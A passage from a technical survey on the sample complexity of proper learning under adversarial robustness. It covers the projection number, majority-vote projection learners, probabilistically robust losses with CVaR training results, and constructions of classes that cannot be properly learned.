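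Their construction has infinitely many pairs of points. In each pair, one point is always positive and the other is always negative, and the hypotheses can label a third point between them either way. The adversary can move exactly one of the two outer points to the middle, but which one varies by pair. A learner that knows all of $\mathcal U$ gives each middle point the label of the outer point that can reach it. A local learner has to guess for every pair it has not seen. If the data are uniform on $3m$ pairs and the learner has $m$ examples, at least two thirds of the pairs are unseen. The guess is wrong half the time, and each wrong guess lets the adversary cause an error on one of the two outer points, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/6.

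The graph dimension accounts for all these cases because it depends on $\mathcal U$ as well as $\mathcal H$. The 2022 paper that introduced it also conjectured that a simpler quantity would suffice. This quantity is the largest $n$ for which the graph has a finite part where every data set has an edge for each of its $n$ examples. When $\mathcal U(x)=\{x\}$, it equals the VC dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the conjecture as open.

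## When can the majority vote be replaced by a single member of the class?

A bagging learner returns a majority vote, which usually lies outside the class. Thresholds on a line are an exception because their majority vote is the median threshold, so bagging is proper for them. Hanneke and Shaeiri extend this to classes in which some member agrees with the vote wherever the vote is nearly unanimous. In the realizable setting, every such class of finite VC dimension has a proper robust learner for all perturbation sets, with the original worst-case loss and benchmark.

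### The projection number

Any finite collection of hypotheses from $\mathcal H$, with repeats allowed, can vote on the label of each point. The dissent at a point is the share of voters that disagree with the majority there. The projection number $k_p$ is the smallest whole number $k\ge2$ such that, for every such collection, some member of $\mathcal H$ agrees with the majority at all points where the dissent is below $1/k$. If no $k$ works, $k_p$ is infinite. A larger $k$ makes the condition easier to satisfy, because the member has to match the majority at fewer points.

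For linear classifiers in the plane, $k_p=4$. To see why $k=3$ is too small, suppose the corners of a triangle have the label $+1$ and its centre has the label $-1$. For each of the four points, some linear classifier mislabels only that point. The majority vote of these four classifiers is right at every point, with 1/4 of them dissenting. Since 1/4 is below 1/3, $k=3$ would require a single linear classifier that fits all four labels. None exists, because a half-plane that contains all three corners also contains the centre.

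With $k=4$, some linear classifier matches the majority at every point where fewer than a quarter of the voters dissent. Suppose there were no such classifier. By a relative of Helly's theorem on convex sets, there would then be a set of at most four of these points on which no linear classifier fits the majority's labels. Fewer than a quarter of the voters dissent at each point, so at least one voter agrees with the majority at all the points in the set. That voter is itself a linear classifier, which is a contradiction.

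Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound*, give this argument for any number of dimensions $n$, along with several other examples:

| Class | $k_p$ |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | 2 |
| Intervals on a line, including unbounded and empty ones | 3 |
| Linear classifiers in $n$ dimensions | $n+2$ |
| Singletons: each hypothesis answers $+1$ at one whole number and $-1$ at all others | infinite |
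| Singletons and the constant classifier $-1$ | 2 |

The class of singletons has infinite $k_p$. The majority vote of $N\ge3$ different singletons is $-1$ everywhere, and at most a $1/N$ fraction of them disagree with it at any point. No singleton matches that vote, and $N$ can be arbitrarily large. Adding the constant $-1$ to the class makes $k_p$ finite.

Bousquet and colleagues studied ordinary PAC learning, where a proper learner always exists but may need more data than an improper one by a factor of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. They showed that a proper learner can avoid this factor if $k_p$ is finite. Their learner combines $k_p+1$ hypotheses at a time, so a single dissenting hypothesis makes up less than $1/k_p$ of the vote. The projected hypothesis can therefore err only where at least two of the $k_p+1$ hypotheses err.

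They also relate $k_p$ to the dual Helly number, which is the smallest $k$ such that every set of labelled points that no hypothesis fits contains $k$ or fewer points that no hypothesis fits. The projection number is never larger, and the two are equal whenever the dual Helly number is finite. (The same idea is older than the name: *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) traces it to work on learning from queries and on distributed learning.)

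### Projecting the vote

Like binomial bagging, Hanneke and Shaeiri's proper learner first runs RERM on every subset of the sample. It then returns a member of $\mathcal H$ that agrees with the majority vote wherever the dissent is below $1/k_p$, rather than the vote itself. If several members qualify, a fixed rule picks one.

Suppose the learner trains without example $(x_i,y_i)$, and the projected hypothesis errs at some witness $z_i$ in $\mathcal U(x_i)$. Then at least a $1/k_p$ share of the RERMs trained without this example also err at $z_i$. Otherwise, the majority would be correct at $z_i$ with less than a $1/k_p$ share disagreeing, so the projected hypothesis would have to match the majority and would be correct there too.

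For the plain majority vote, the corresponding share was 1/2. Let $q$ be the number of examples on which the projected hypothesis fails after training on all the others. With $1/k_p$ in place of 1/2, the same counting proof gives, for $q>d$,

$$2^{q/(4k_p)}\;\le\;4k_p\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^d .$$

This limits $q$ to order $k_p\,d\log k_p$, whatever the sample size. For linear classifiers in the plane, with $d=3$ and $k_p=4$, the exact sum in Sauer's lemma gives $q\le444$. About 4,440 examples are then enough to reduce the expected robust risk to 0.1 for all perturbation sets.

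RERM alone has no such guarantee, even for linear classifiers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use perturbation sets that are unions of cells on a sphere, and they limit how far the decision boundary may lie from the origin. Without that limit, the class contains classifiers that are correct on the whole sphere, but RERM may still return a classifier that is wrong on a small cap. The cap may lie in a cell that belongs to the perturbation sets of $m$ data points missing from the sample. If the data are uniform on $2m$ points, the robust risk is then 1/2.

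Projection avoids this outcome on most samples because it uses RERMs trained on many different subsets. The projected hypothesis need not be a RERM, and it can err on a training example if enough of the RERMs trained without that example err at the same perturbation.

### Staying proper with high probability

The bound on $q$ controls the expected robust risk. To get a guarantee with probability $1-\delta$, the improper learner took a majority over votes from many sample sizes, but that would leave the class again. Hanneke and Shaeiri choose one hypothesis instead:

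1. For every $t$ from about $m/4$ to $m-1$, project the vote trained on the first $t$ examples. This gives a list of members of $\mathcal H$. With high probability, their average robust risk is at most of order $(k_p\,d\log k_p+\log(1/\delta))/m$.
2. Pick order $\log(1/\delta)$ hypotheses from the list at random. At least half of the list has robust risk no more than twice the average, so seven picks all miss that half with probability at most 1/128.
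3. Measure the robust error of each pick on examples held out from training, and return the pick with the lowest.

The last step needs no uniform convergence over $\mathcal H$, because the candidates are few and do not depend on the held-out examples. Projecting the list into $\mathcal H$ a second time would also keep the learner proper, but it would give a worse bound. If the projected hypothesis failed on an example, this would only imply that a $1/k_p$ share of the list fails there too, so its robust risk could be $k_p$ times the list's average.

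In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed is therefore at most of order

$$\frac{k_p\,d\log k_p+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This improves on the earlier result even without an adversary. Bousquet and colleagues had a bound of order $k_p^2\,(d\log k_p+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ for ordinary proper learning.

Staying in the class can still require many more examples. For linear classifiers on images with 3,072 values, $k_p=3{,}074$, so the factor $k_p\ln k_p$ is about 25,000. RERM doesn't need this factor when the perturbation sets are norm balls. In ordinary learning, Bousquet and colleagues proved that the support vector machine, which is also proper, needs only order $(n+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples. The projection learner may also be impractical to run, since $k_p$ guarantees that a suitable member of the class exists but gives no method for finding it.

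### Checking the hard classes

The class that Montasser and colleagues built in 2019 has no proper robust learner, so its projection number must be infinite. In the three-ball problem, the majority vote of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ is $+1$ everywhere, and 1/3 of the votes dissent at each private point. No member of the class matches this majority vote, so $k=2$ fails and $k_p$ is at least 3.

For $\mathcal H_m$, let all $\binom{3m}{m}$ hypotheses vote. Again the majority is $+1$ at every private point, and only one voter dissents at each. Every member outputs $-1$ at one of these points, so $k_p\ge\binom{3m}{m}$. Equality holds because the argument for linear classifiers also shows that $k_p\le N$ for any finite class of $N\ge2$ hypotheses. Suppose no member matched the majority at all points with dissent below $1/N$. For each member, we could then pick one of these points where it disagrees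 with the majority. Some voter would agree with the majority at all $N$ chosen points, which is impossible because every voter is a member.

The full class is the union of the $\mathcal H_m$ over all $m$, where each hypothesis labels the centres of every other block $-1$. In the balls of block $m$, the majority vote of the hypotheses from that block is $+1$, and still at most one of them outputs $-1$ at any point. A hypothesis from block $m$ disagrees with this majority at its own private points, and a hypothesis from another block disagrees at the centres of block $m$. So $k_p$ is at least $\binom{3m}{m}$ for every $m$, and is therefore infinite.

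The bounded linear classifiers of Bhattacharjee and colleagues also have infinite $k_p$. Arbitrarily many of them can be positive on disjoint caps of a sphere just outside the distance limit. At most one of these is positive at any point on the sphere, so their majority vote is $-1$ on the whole sphere, but every classifier in the class is positive somewhere on it. Without the distance limit, $k_p$ drops to $n+2$, and a proper learner exists for these perturbation sets too.

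A large but finite $k_p$ can make the sample bound much larger than necessary. For $\mathcal H_{10}$, $k_p$ is about 30 million, so the bound is of order 500 million divided by $\varepsilon$. Since the class is finite, RERM needs only about $(17+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, where 17 is the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. Some growth with $k_p$ is still unavoidable, because on $\mathcal H_m$ every proper learner needs more than $m \ge 0.52\ln k_p$ examples to reach robust risk 1/8 when $\delta$ is small enough. There remains an exponential gap between this lower bound, of order $\log k_p$, and the upper bound, of order $k_p\log k_p$. Hanneke and Shaeiri give only the upper bound.

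### The perturbation sets still matter

Hanneke and Shaeiri prove only that finite $k_p$ is sufficient, and for some perturbation sets it is not necessary. For example, when $\mathcal U(x)=\{x\}$, the class of singletons has infinite $k_p$, but Bousquet and colleagues give a proper learner for it that achieves the optimal rate. If the sample contains a positive example, the learner returns the singleton at that point. Otherwise, it returns the singleton just above the largest number in the sample.

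Singletons can also be properly learnable with an adversary, as in the grid example by Cullina and colleagues, but other perturbation sets make the same kind of class impossible to learn properly. One such construction divides the whole numbers into $\binom{3m}{m}$ non-empty cells, one for each set $A$ of $m$ indices out of $1,\dots,3m$. As in the sphere construction, $\mathcal U(x_i)$ is the union of the cells whose index set contains $i$, and every $x_i$ has the label $-1$. A singleton whose positive point lies in the cell for $A$ fails at exactly the $m$ data points $x_i$ with $i\in A$. If the data are uniform on a hidden set of $2m$ points, every proper learner with $m$ examples has an expected robust risk of at least 1/4 for some choice of that set. Using different data points for each $m$ gives one family of perturbation sets for which proper learners fail at every sample size.

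The projection number $k_p$ depends only on $\mathcal H$, so it is infinite in all these cases and can't distinguish the perturbation sets that allow proper learning from those that don't. If $k_p$ is finite, as it is for the singletons once the constant $-1$ is added, a proper learner exists for every perturbation set. Neither paper establishes whether proper learning fails for some perturbation sets whenever $k_p$ is infinite.

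The guarantee also covers only the realizable setting, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's preprint only sketches the proof. When no hypothesis is perfect, RERM may err on examples it trained on. The projected hypothesis can then fail on any example for which a $1/k_p$ share of the RERMs trained without that example err at the same perturbation. Repeating the earlier agnostic calculation with this share bounds the robust risk only by about $k_p$ times the best robust risk in the class, plus a term that shrinks with the sample size. With $k_p=4$ and a best robust risk of 0.05, the bound is about 0.2 even with unlimited data. Tuning the vote's cut-off removed the corresponding factor of 2 for the improper learner, but a vote with a different cut-off need not be close to any member of $\mathcal H$.

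## Does ignoring a small share of the perturbations make proper learning possible?

A finite projection number $k_p$ guarantees a proper learner under the original worst-case loss. For other classes, one could relax the loss by ignoring a small share of the perturbations. This makes some classes properly learnable, including the one that Montasser and colleagues built on ordinary balls, but Raman and colleagues proved that other classes of VC dimension 1 still have no proper learner.

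### Forgiving rare errors

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed the relaxed loss in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They argue that a few rare events cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case robustness, and they cite work suggesting that adversarial examples lie in regions of very small volume. Adversarial training treats all perturbations alike, so it may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs to guard against perturbations in those regions. Control theorists often handle similar problems by requiring a guarantee to hold with high probability instead of in every case.

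Let $\mu_x$ be the distribution of the perturbed point when the perturbation of $x$ is drawn from the perturbation measure $\mu$. The $\rho$-probabilistic robust loss is

$$\ell^{\rho}_{\mu}(h;(x,y))=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Pr_{z\sim\mu_x}[h(z)\neq y]>\rho,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

for a fixed $\rho$ in $[0,1)$. Robey and colleagues consider perturbations that add a vector to $x$. Raman and colleagues allow any set of perturbation functions, with a measure $\mu$ over the functions that does not depend on $x$. They describe the adversary as "lazy", because it draws a perturbation at random instead of searching for the worst one.

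Even $\rho=0$ is weaker than worst-case robustness, because the loss ignores any set of perturbations with probability zero. In the class of Montasser and colleagues, every hypothesis outputs $-1$ only at isolated points. If $\mu$ is uniform on each ball, the loss of every hypothesis is therefore 0 on every positive example and 1 on every negative example. All hypotheses then have the same expected loss on any given distribution, so a proper learner can return any of them without seeing data.

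As $\rho$ grows, the loss forgives more. For a linear classifier and a uniform measure on a ball, $\rho=1/2$ gives back the ordinary loss, since the classifier errs on more than half of the ball exactly when it errs at the centre. This is not the same as averaging over perturbations: a point with 40% of its perturbations misclassified has average loss 0.4 but loss 0 at $\rho=1/2$. (The 2022 paper says that $\rho=1/2$ recovers the average for symmetric measures. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, leaves this remark out.)

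In high dimensions, a tiny $\rho$ already makes a large difference. Suppose the perturbation set is a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions. A linear classifier that is correct at the centre errs on at most a $\rho$ share of the ball if its boundary is at least a distance

$$v_\rho\approx\frac{r\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt n}$$

from the centre, where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\rho$. For $n=3{,}072$ and $\rho=0.01$, this is about 4% of $r$. Even if the loss forgives only one perturbation in a million, the required distance is under 9% of $r$.

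Robey and colleagues apply this calculation to two Gaussian clouds. For any fixed $\rho$ between 0 and 1/2, the best linear classifier's probabilistic robust risk exceeds the lowest possible ordinary risk by only order $1/\sqrt n$, while the gap for worst-case robustness does not shrink as $n$ grows. They conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy vanishes in high dimensions. But the requirement also becomes much weaker there. With $n=3{,}072$, a classifier can meet it at $\rho=0.01$ even though an adversary needs only a twentieth of its allowed distance to change the label.

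### Training on the worst few perturbations

The relaxed loss jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods can't minimise it directly. Robey and colleagues start from a smooth loss $f$, such as cross-entropy, and minimise its average over the worst $\rho$ share of perturbations. In finance this quantity is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\rho}(f)=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\mu_x}\big[\max(0,\,f(z)-\alpha)\big]\Big\}.$$

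The training algorithm draws 20 random perturbations of each image. It takes a few gradient steps to move the threshold $\alpha$ towards the value that a $\rho$ share of the losses exceed, then updates the network using only the perturbations with losses above $\alpha$. This takes less compute than adversarial training because it doesn't search for a worst perturbation. At $\rho=1$, the objective is the average loss over random perturbations. As $\rho$ falls to zero, the objective approaches the largest loss, ignoring sets of perturbations with probability zero.

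In 2022, Robey and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 with a residual network of 18 layers. The perturbations were uniform, with each pixel value changing by at most 8/255. The last two columns below give the percentage of test images that the network labels correctly on at least 90% or 99% of random perturbations:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Correct at $\rho=0.1$ | Correct at $\rho=0.01$ |
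|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 1.25 | 86.35 | 79.17 |
| Standard, on randomly perturbed images | 94.21 | 1.08 | 86.35 | 79.19 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 83.18 | 82.32 |
| DALE, an earlier adversarial method by Robey and others | 84.83 | 50.02 | 83.77 | 82.90 |
| CVaR training | 93.82 | 0.71 | 91.45 | 88.55 |

CVaR training has the best result at both levels and loses only about half a point of clean accuracy. At $\rho=0.01$ it leads DALE by 5.65 points, slightly less than the "more than six" that the paper claims over all baselines. The network tolerates random noise, but under the PGD attack, which searches for harmful perturbations, its accuracy is below 1%, lower than the standard network's.

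It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from concentrating on the worst perturbations. Robey and colleagues chose the training value of $\rho$ by cross-validation from values up to 4, and they found that larger values tended to do better, perhaps because training is unstable when $\rho$ is small. But at $\rho\ge1$, the algorithm no longer singles out the worst perturbations. If $\alpha$ starts at zero, it averages the gradients over all 20 perturbations.

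Later work often measures the share of harmless perturbations without a threshold, as the guide *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) does. *PRBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares training methods under uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, derive a training objective from a lower bound on the share of random perturbations that a network classifies correctly. They write the bound in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions, but it simplifies to

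$$\Pr_z[\text{error}]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E_z[\text{cross-entropy}]}{\ln 2} .$$

This follows from Markov's inequality, because when a network errs, it gives the true class a probability of at most 1/2, so its cross-entropy is at least $\ln2$. The objective is therefore the average loss over random perturbations. Zhang and colleagues estimate its gradient in a new way, by sampling adversarial examples and giving less weight to those with high loss. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

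### Using up the allowance

Raman and colleagues show that proper learners can fail under this loss by giving every hypothesis the same errors on a $\rho$ share of each ball. The loss ignores no more than that share, so any further error counts.

Let $\rho=0.10$ and consider again the three disjoint balls with positive centres $x_1,x_2,x_3$. In each ball, all three hypotheses answer $-1$ on a common region with exactly 0.10 of the ball's volume. The ball around $x_i$ also contains a sliver, outside the common region and with 0.01 of the ball's volume, where only $h_i$ answers $-1$. All three hypotheses answer $+1$ everywhere else.

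| Hypothesis | Error share at $x_1$ | Error share at $x_2$ | Error share at $x_3$ | Losses at $x_1,x_2,x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1, 0, 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0, 1, 0 |
| $h_3$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0, 0, 1 |

An error share of 0.10 does not exceed $\rho$, so the loss is 0, while a share of 0.11 gives loss 1. These are the same losses as in the original three-ball problem, so every proper learner again has an expected risk of at least 1/4.

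The VC dimension is still 1. Every hypothesis gives the common regions the same label, and the slivers behave like the private error points.

The errors now have positive volume, so the proof depends on the jump in the loss at $\rho$ rather than on isolated points. When $\rho$ separates error shares of 0.10 and 0.11, the first counts as complete success and the second as complete failure, even though telling them apart by random sampling, with a 5% chance of a mistake either way, would take about 10,000 perturbations per example. Losses that change gradually with the error share don't have this problem.

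This class is hard only for $0.10 \le \rho < 0.11$. At $\rho=0.11$ all the losses in the table are 0, and at $\rho=0.09$ they are all 1. They are also all 1 under the worst-case loss, so a proper learner could return any hypothesis and match the best in the class. For these data, relaxing the loss makes proper learning harder.

### From slivers to a theorem

For larger samples, Raman and colleagues adapt the $3m$-ball construction of Montasser and colleagues. Each hypothesis errs on the common region in every ball and on a small region of its own in the $m$ balls where it must fail. The losses are the same as in the earlier construction, so the same lower bound holds for every proper learner given $m$ examples.

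The slivers have to shrink quickly as $m$ grows. Each ball needs as many slivers as it had private points before, which is about ten million for $m=10$. With $\rho=0.10$, each sliver must on average take up less than 0.00000009 of the ball. This makes the class more contrived, but the proof works as long as every sliver has positive volume.

To rule out every sample size with one class, each $m$ again gets its own block of balls. A single point doesn't affect the loss, so changing a hypothesis's labels at the centres of the balls in other blocks no longer makes it fail there. Raman and colleagues therefore add another region of positive volume to each ball. Hypotheses from the ball's own block label this region $+1$. Those from other blocks label both this region and the common region $-1$, so they misclassify more than a share $\rho$ of the perturbations and their loss is 1.

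The VC dimension remains 1. Points in the common regions always get the label $-1$, the new regions replace the centres, and the slivers replace the private points.

For every $\rho$ in $[0,1)$, there is a class, depending on $\rho$, that has VC dimension at most 1 but no proper learner under the $\rho$-probabilistic robust loss. This holds even when the perturbation sets are norm balls and $\mu$ is uniform, the setting Robey and colleagues used in their experiments. At $\rho=0$ there is no common region, but the slivers are still necessary because the loss would ignore isolated errors.

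As before, the learner fails because it must output a hypothesis from the class. A majority vote over any three different hypotheses from the right block errs only on the common regions, because no two hypotheses share a sliver. It errs on exactly a $\rho$ share of every ball in the block, so its loss on these data is zero.

### A class for which the relaxation helps

Robey and colleagues state in a proposition that for every $\rho_0$ between 0 and 1/2, there exists a class for which the sample size is of order $\log(1/\rho_0)$ at $\rho=0$ but constant for $\rho$ between $\rho_0$ and $1-\rho_0$. The thesis restates this proposition, also for one class at a time. Robey and colleagues also list among their contributions that probabilistically robust learning has the same sample complexity as ordinary learning, which would contradict the theorem if it applied to all classes.

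Their class has the same kind of slivers as Raman and colleagues' class, but no common regions. For $\rho_0=0.10$ they use five balls with 16 slivers in each, and a hypothesis errs on at most one sliver per ball. Such an error counts as a failure at $\rho=0$. At $\rho=0.10$ it doesn't, because each sliver takes up at most 0.02 of its ball, well below the allowed share of 0.10. All hypotheses then have the same loss on every example, so the learner can return any of them. The two results don't conflict, because in Raman and colleagues' class errors on the common regions already use up the allowance.

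However, the proposition's claim about $\rho=0$ is flawed. The proof shows that the loss class has a large VC dimension, which affects uniform convergence. But the hypothesis class includes the hypothesis with no slivers, which predicts $+1$ everywhere and minimises the loss on every example. A proper learner could therefore return it without any data, even at $\rho=0$. One can repair the example by keeping only the hypotheses that fail on a fixed number of balls, as Montasser and colleagues did. A proper learner then needs more data at $\rho=0$ as the number of balls grows, but still needs none at $\rho=\rho_0$.

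### Finitely many perturbations

Proper learning is possible for every VC class if there are only finitely many perturbation functions. With at most $K$ of them, Raman and colleagues prove that minimising the average $\rho$-probabilistic robust loss on the training sample is enough. For any $\rho$ and any measure on the $K$ functions, the number of examples needed is at most of order

$$\frac{d\ln K+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

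The proof is nearly the same as for the worst-case loss with finite perturbation sets. Two hypotheses that agree on all perturbed versions of the sample err on the same share of each example's perturbations and therefore have the same losses, so the VC dimension of the loss class is again at most of order $d\log K$.

Having finitely many perturbations also limits the sliver construction, because each sliver must contain at least one perturbation of its own. Suppose $K=10{,}000$, all perturbations are equally likely, and $\rho=0.10$. The common region takes 1,000 perturbations, which leaves 9,000 for the slivers. That is enough for the hard class for $m=6$, which needs 6,188 slivers in each ball, but not for the one for $m=7$, which needs 38,760.

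Drawing $K$ random shifts once and training against those would make any perturbation set finite, but the guarantee would then hold for the chosen shifts and not necessarily for the whole ball. In the hard class for $m=10$, 1,000 random shifts would miss every sliver of a typical hypothesis with probability above 99.9%. Almost all hypotheses would then have the same training loss, so the learner could not tell which of them exceed the allowance on the full ball.

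## Which relaxed losses can every VC class learn properly?

Every class of finite VC dimension is properly learnable under any loss that changes gradually with the share of perturbations that cause an error. Raman and colleagues proved this for every set of perturbation functions and every measure $\mu$ on it. The learner only has to minimise the average loss on the training sample. The result doesn't cover the $\rho$-probabilistic robust loss, which jumps from 0 to 1 as that share passes $\rho$.

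### Losses without a jump

Let $p$ be the share of perturbations of $x$ at which $h$ errs, $p=\Pr_{g\sim\mu}[h(g(x))\neq y]$. Raman and colleagues work with the label times the classifier's average output,

$$t=y\,\mathbb E_{g\sim\mu}[h(g(x))] .$$

The product $y\,h(g(x))$ is $+1$ when the classifier is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so $t=(1-p)-p=1-2p$. Therefore $t$ and $p$ determine each other. A classifier that is right on every perturbation has $t=1$, and one that is wrong on half has $t=0$.

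A function $\ell$ is $L$-Lipschitz if $|\ell(s)-\ell(t)|\le L\,|s-t|$ for all $s$ and $t$, which means that its slope never exceeds $L$. The family consists of all losses of the form $\ell(t)$ with $\ell$ Lipschitz:

| Loss | In terms of $t$ | In terms of $p$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | $(1-t)/2$ | $p$ | $1/2$ |
| Hinge | $1-t$ | $2p$ | $1$ |
| Squared | $(1-t)^2$ | $4p^2$ | $4$ |
| Exponential | $e^{-t}$ | $e^{2p-1}$ | $e$ |
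| Ramp | $\min\big(\tfrac{1-t}{2\rho},1\big)$ | $\min\big(\tfrac p\rho,1\big)$ | $\tfrac1{2\rho}$ |

Since $t$ always lies between $-1$ and $1$, only the slopes of the squared and exponential losses on that interval matter, even though both losses get arbitrarily steep on the whole real line. The hinge loss is twice the average-case loss, so it has the same minimisers.

The average-case loss corresponds to data augmentation, which Robey and colleagues trace back to 1992. The expected average-case loss of $h$ is its ordinary risk on the distribution obtained by drawing an example and then perturbing it at random. By standard VC theory, ERM on one random perturbation of each training example is therefore enough to learn every VC class properly.

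The ramp loss rises linearly from 0 at $p=0$ to 1 at $p=\rho$ and stays there. At $\rho=1$ it equals the average-case loss. It gets stricter as $\rho$ falls, and in the limit $\rho\to 0$ any positive share of errors gives a loss of 1. It is also what CVaR training would minimise if applied to the 0–1 loss, because the average loss over the worst $\rho$ share of perturbations is 1 if $p\ge\rho$ and $p/\rho$ otherwise. Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) add in *It begins with a boundary* that the ramp is the smallest concave function of $p$ that is never below the threshold loss.

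Robey and colleagues discuss another relaxation, a soft maximum with a parameter $\tau$. For the 0–1 loss it equals

$$\frac1\tau\ln\big(1+p\,(e^\tau-1)\big),$$

so it belongs to the family too, with $L=(e^\tau-1)/(2\tau)$. This is about 15 at $\tau=5$ and about 1,100 at $\tau=10$. Robey and colleagues report that its gradients become unstable for large $\tau$ when one trains deep networks.

### Why minimising the average loss works

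ERM works if the Rademacher complexity of the loss class goes to zero as the sample size $m$ grows. Raman and colleagues prove this in three steps.

By the Ledoux–Talagrand contraction principle, applying an $L$-Lipschitz function to every member of a class multiplies its Rademacher complexity by at most $L$. We can therefore remove the Lipschitz function and bound the Rademacher complexity of the class of functions $y\,\mathbb E_g[h(g(x))]$.

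**Take the average over perturbations out of the supremum.** The labels drop out, because $\sigma_iy_i$ is a random sign just as $\sigma_i$ is. Jensen's inequality then gives

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\mathbb E_g\Big[\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i h(g(x_i))\Big]\Big]\;\le\;\mathbb E_g\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i h(g(x_i))\Big].$$

On the left, one hypothesis has to match the signs on average over all $g$. On the right, we can pick a different hypothesis for each $g$, so the match is at least as good.

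**The ordinary bound applies.** For any fixed $g$, $g(x_1),\dots,g(x_m)$ are $m$ points and $\mathcal H$ has VC dimension $d$, so the inner expectation is at most of order $\sqrt{d\ln(m/d)/m}$. Its average over $g$ therefore satisfies the same bound.

The complexity of the loss class is thus at most of order $L\sqrt{d\ln(m/d)/m}$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best expected loss in $\mathcal H$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, ERM needs a number of examples of order

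$$\frac{d\,L^2\ln(L/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

(The lemma in the May 2023 preprint has $\ln(L/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(L/\varepsilon)$. This looks like a misprint, since the lemma's own proof and the theorem after it both have $\varepsilon$.)

This bound depends on neither the number of perturbations nor $\mu$. Raman and colleagues assume that $\mu$ is the same for every $x$ and leave other measures to future work, but their proof works with little change when each $x_i$ has its own distribution of perturbed points. In that case, we draw $z_1,\dots,z_m$ independently from these distributions. The second step then uses an average over $(z_1,\dots,z_m)$ instead of $g$, and the third applies to the points $z_i$. The proof only requires that the perturbations be drawn without using $h$.

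The loss $\ell$ need not be Lipschitz, because continuity is enough for uniform convergence. Every continuous function on $[-1,1]$ is within $\varepsilon/4$ of some Lipschitz function, though $L$ now depends on $\varepsilon$, so the sample size may grow faster as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For example, the loss $\sqrt p$ is infinitely steep at $p=0$. Replacing it by $p/\varepsilon$ for $p\le\varepsilon^2$ changes it by at most $\varepsilon/4$ and gives $L=1/(2\varepsilon)$, so order $d/\varepsilon^4$ examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

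A loss doesn't even have to be continuous in $t$ for every VC class to be properly learnable. Raman and colleagues give the example of the ordinary 0–1 loss, which ignores the perturbations. It isn't a Lipschitz function of $t$, yet ERM learns every VC class under it.

### Where the proof breaks for the worst-case loss

The worst-case loss has a supremum over perturbations where the losses above have an average. Its Rademacher complexity is

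$$\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,\sup_{g}\mathbf 1[h(g(x_i))\neq y_i]\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The worst $g$ depends on $h$ and on the example, so we can't fix the perturbations first and choose the hypothesis afterwards.

For example, the worst-case losses of Montasser and colleagues' private-point class shatter any number of centres, so this complexity stays at 1/2 for every $m$.

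The theorem is consistent with the class of slivers having no proper learner under the threshold loss. Under the average-case loss, returning the wrong hypothesis, with an error share of 0.11 instead of 0.10, raises the loss by only 0.01. A Lipschitz loss that changed by 1 across the smallest slivers in the $m=10$ version would need $L$ above 5 million, and the sample bound grows with $L^2$.

### The price of a steep ramp

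The same factor makes a strict ramp expensive. Take $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, and leave out the unstated constant and the $\delta$ term:

| Loss | $L$ | $d\,L^2\ln(L/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | 0.5 | about 400 |
| Ramp, $\rho=0.1$ | 5 | about 98,000 |
| Ramp, $\rho=0.01$ | 50 | about 15.5 million |

Dividing $\rho$ by 10 multiplies the bound by about 160. Raman and colleagues give no matching lower bound, so the number of samples actually needed could be smaller.

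Fewer examples are certainly enough if some hypothesis in $\mathcal H$ has zero expected ramp loss. That hypothesis has zero ordinary risk on randomly perturbed data, so ordinary ERM on one random perturbation per example brings the learner's risk on such data below $\varepsilon\rho$ with order $d\ln(1/(\varepsilon\rho))/(\varepsilon\rho)$ examples. The ramp loss is at most $p/\rho$, so its expectation is then below $\varepsilon$. For $\rho=0.01$ this takes about 69,000 examples instead of 15.5 million, again ignoring constants. The learner is data augmentation, and it never has to estimate $p$ at any training point.

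In the general case ERM does need those estimates, and finding the minimiser may be computationally hard. The theorem only concerns the number of examples.

### What a low ramp loss guarantees

The ramp equals 1 whenever $p>\rho$, so it is never below the threshold loss. If the learned classifier has an expected ramp loss of 0.05, the share of perturbations that are harmful exceeds $\rho$ for at most 5% of points. This bound does not depend on the other hypotheses in the class.

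The learner is only guaranteed to come close to the best expected ramp loss in $\mathcal H$, which may be high. In the three-ball sliver class, all error shares are at least 0.10, so the ramp loss at $\rho=0.10$ is 1 for every hypothesis at every centre. One hypothesis has zero threshold loss on the data, but minimising the ramp loss cannot distinguish it from the others, and the guarantee does not require the learner to find it.

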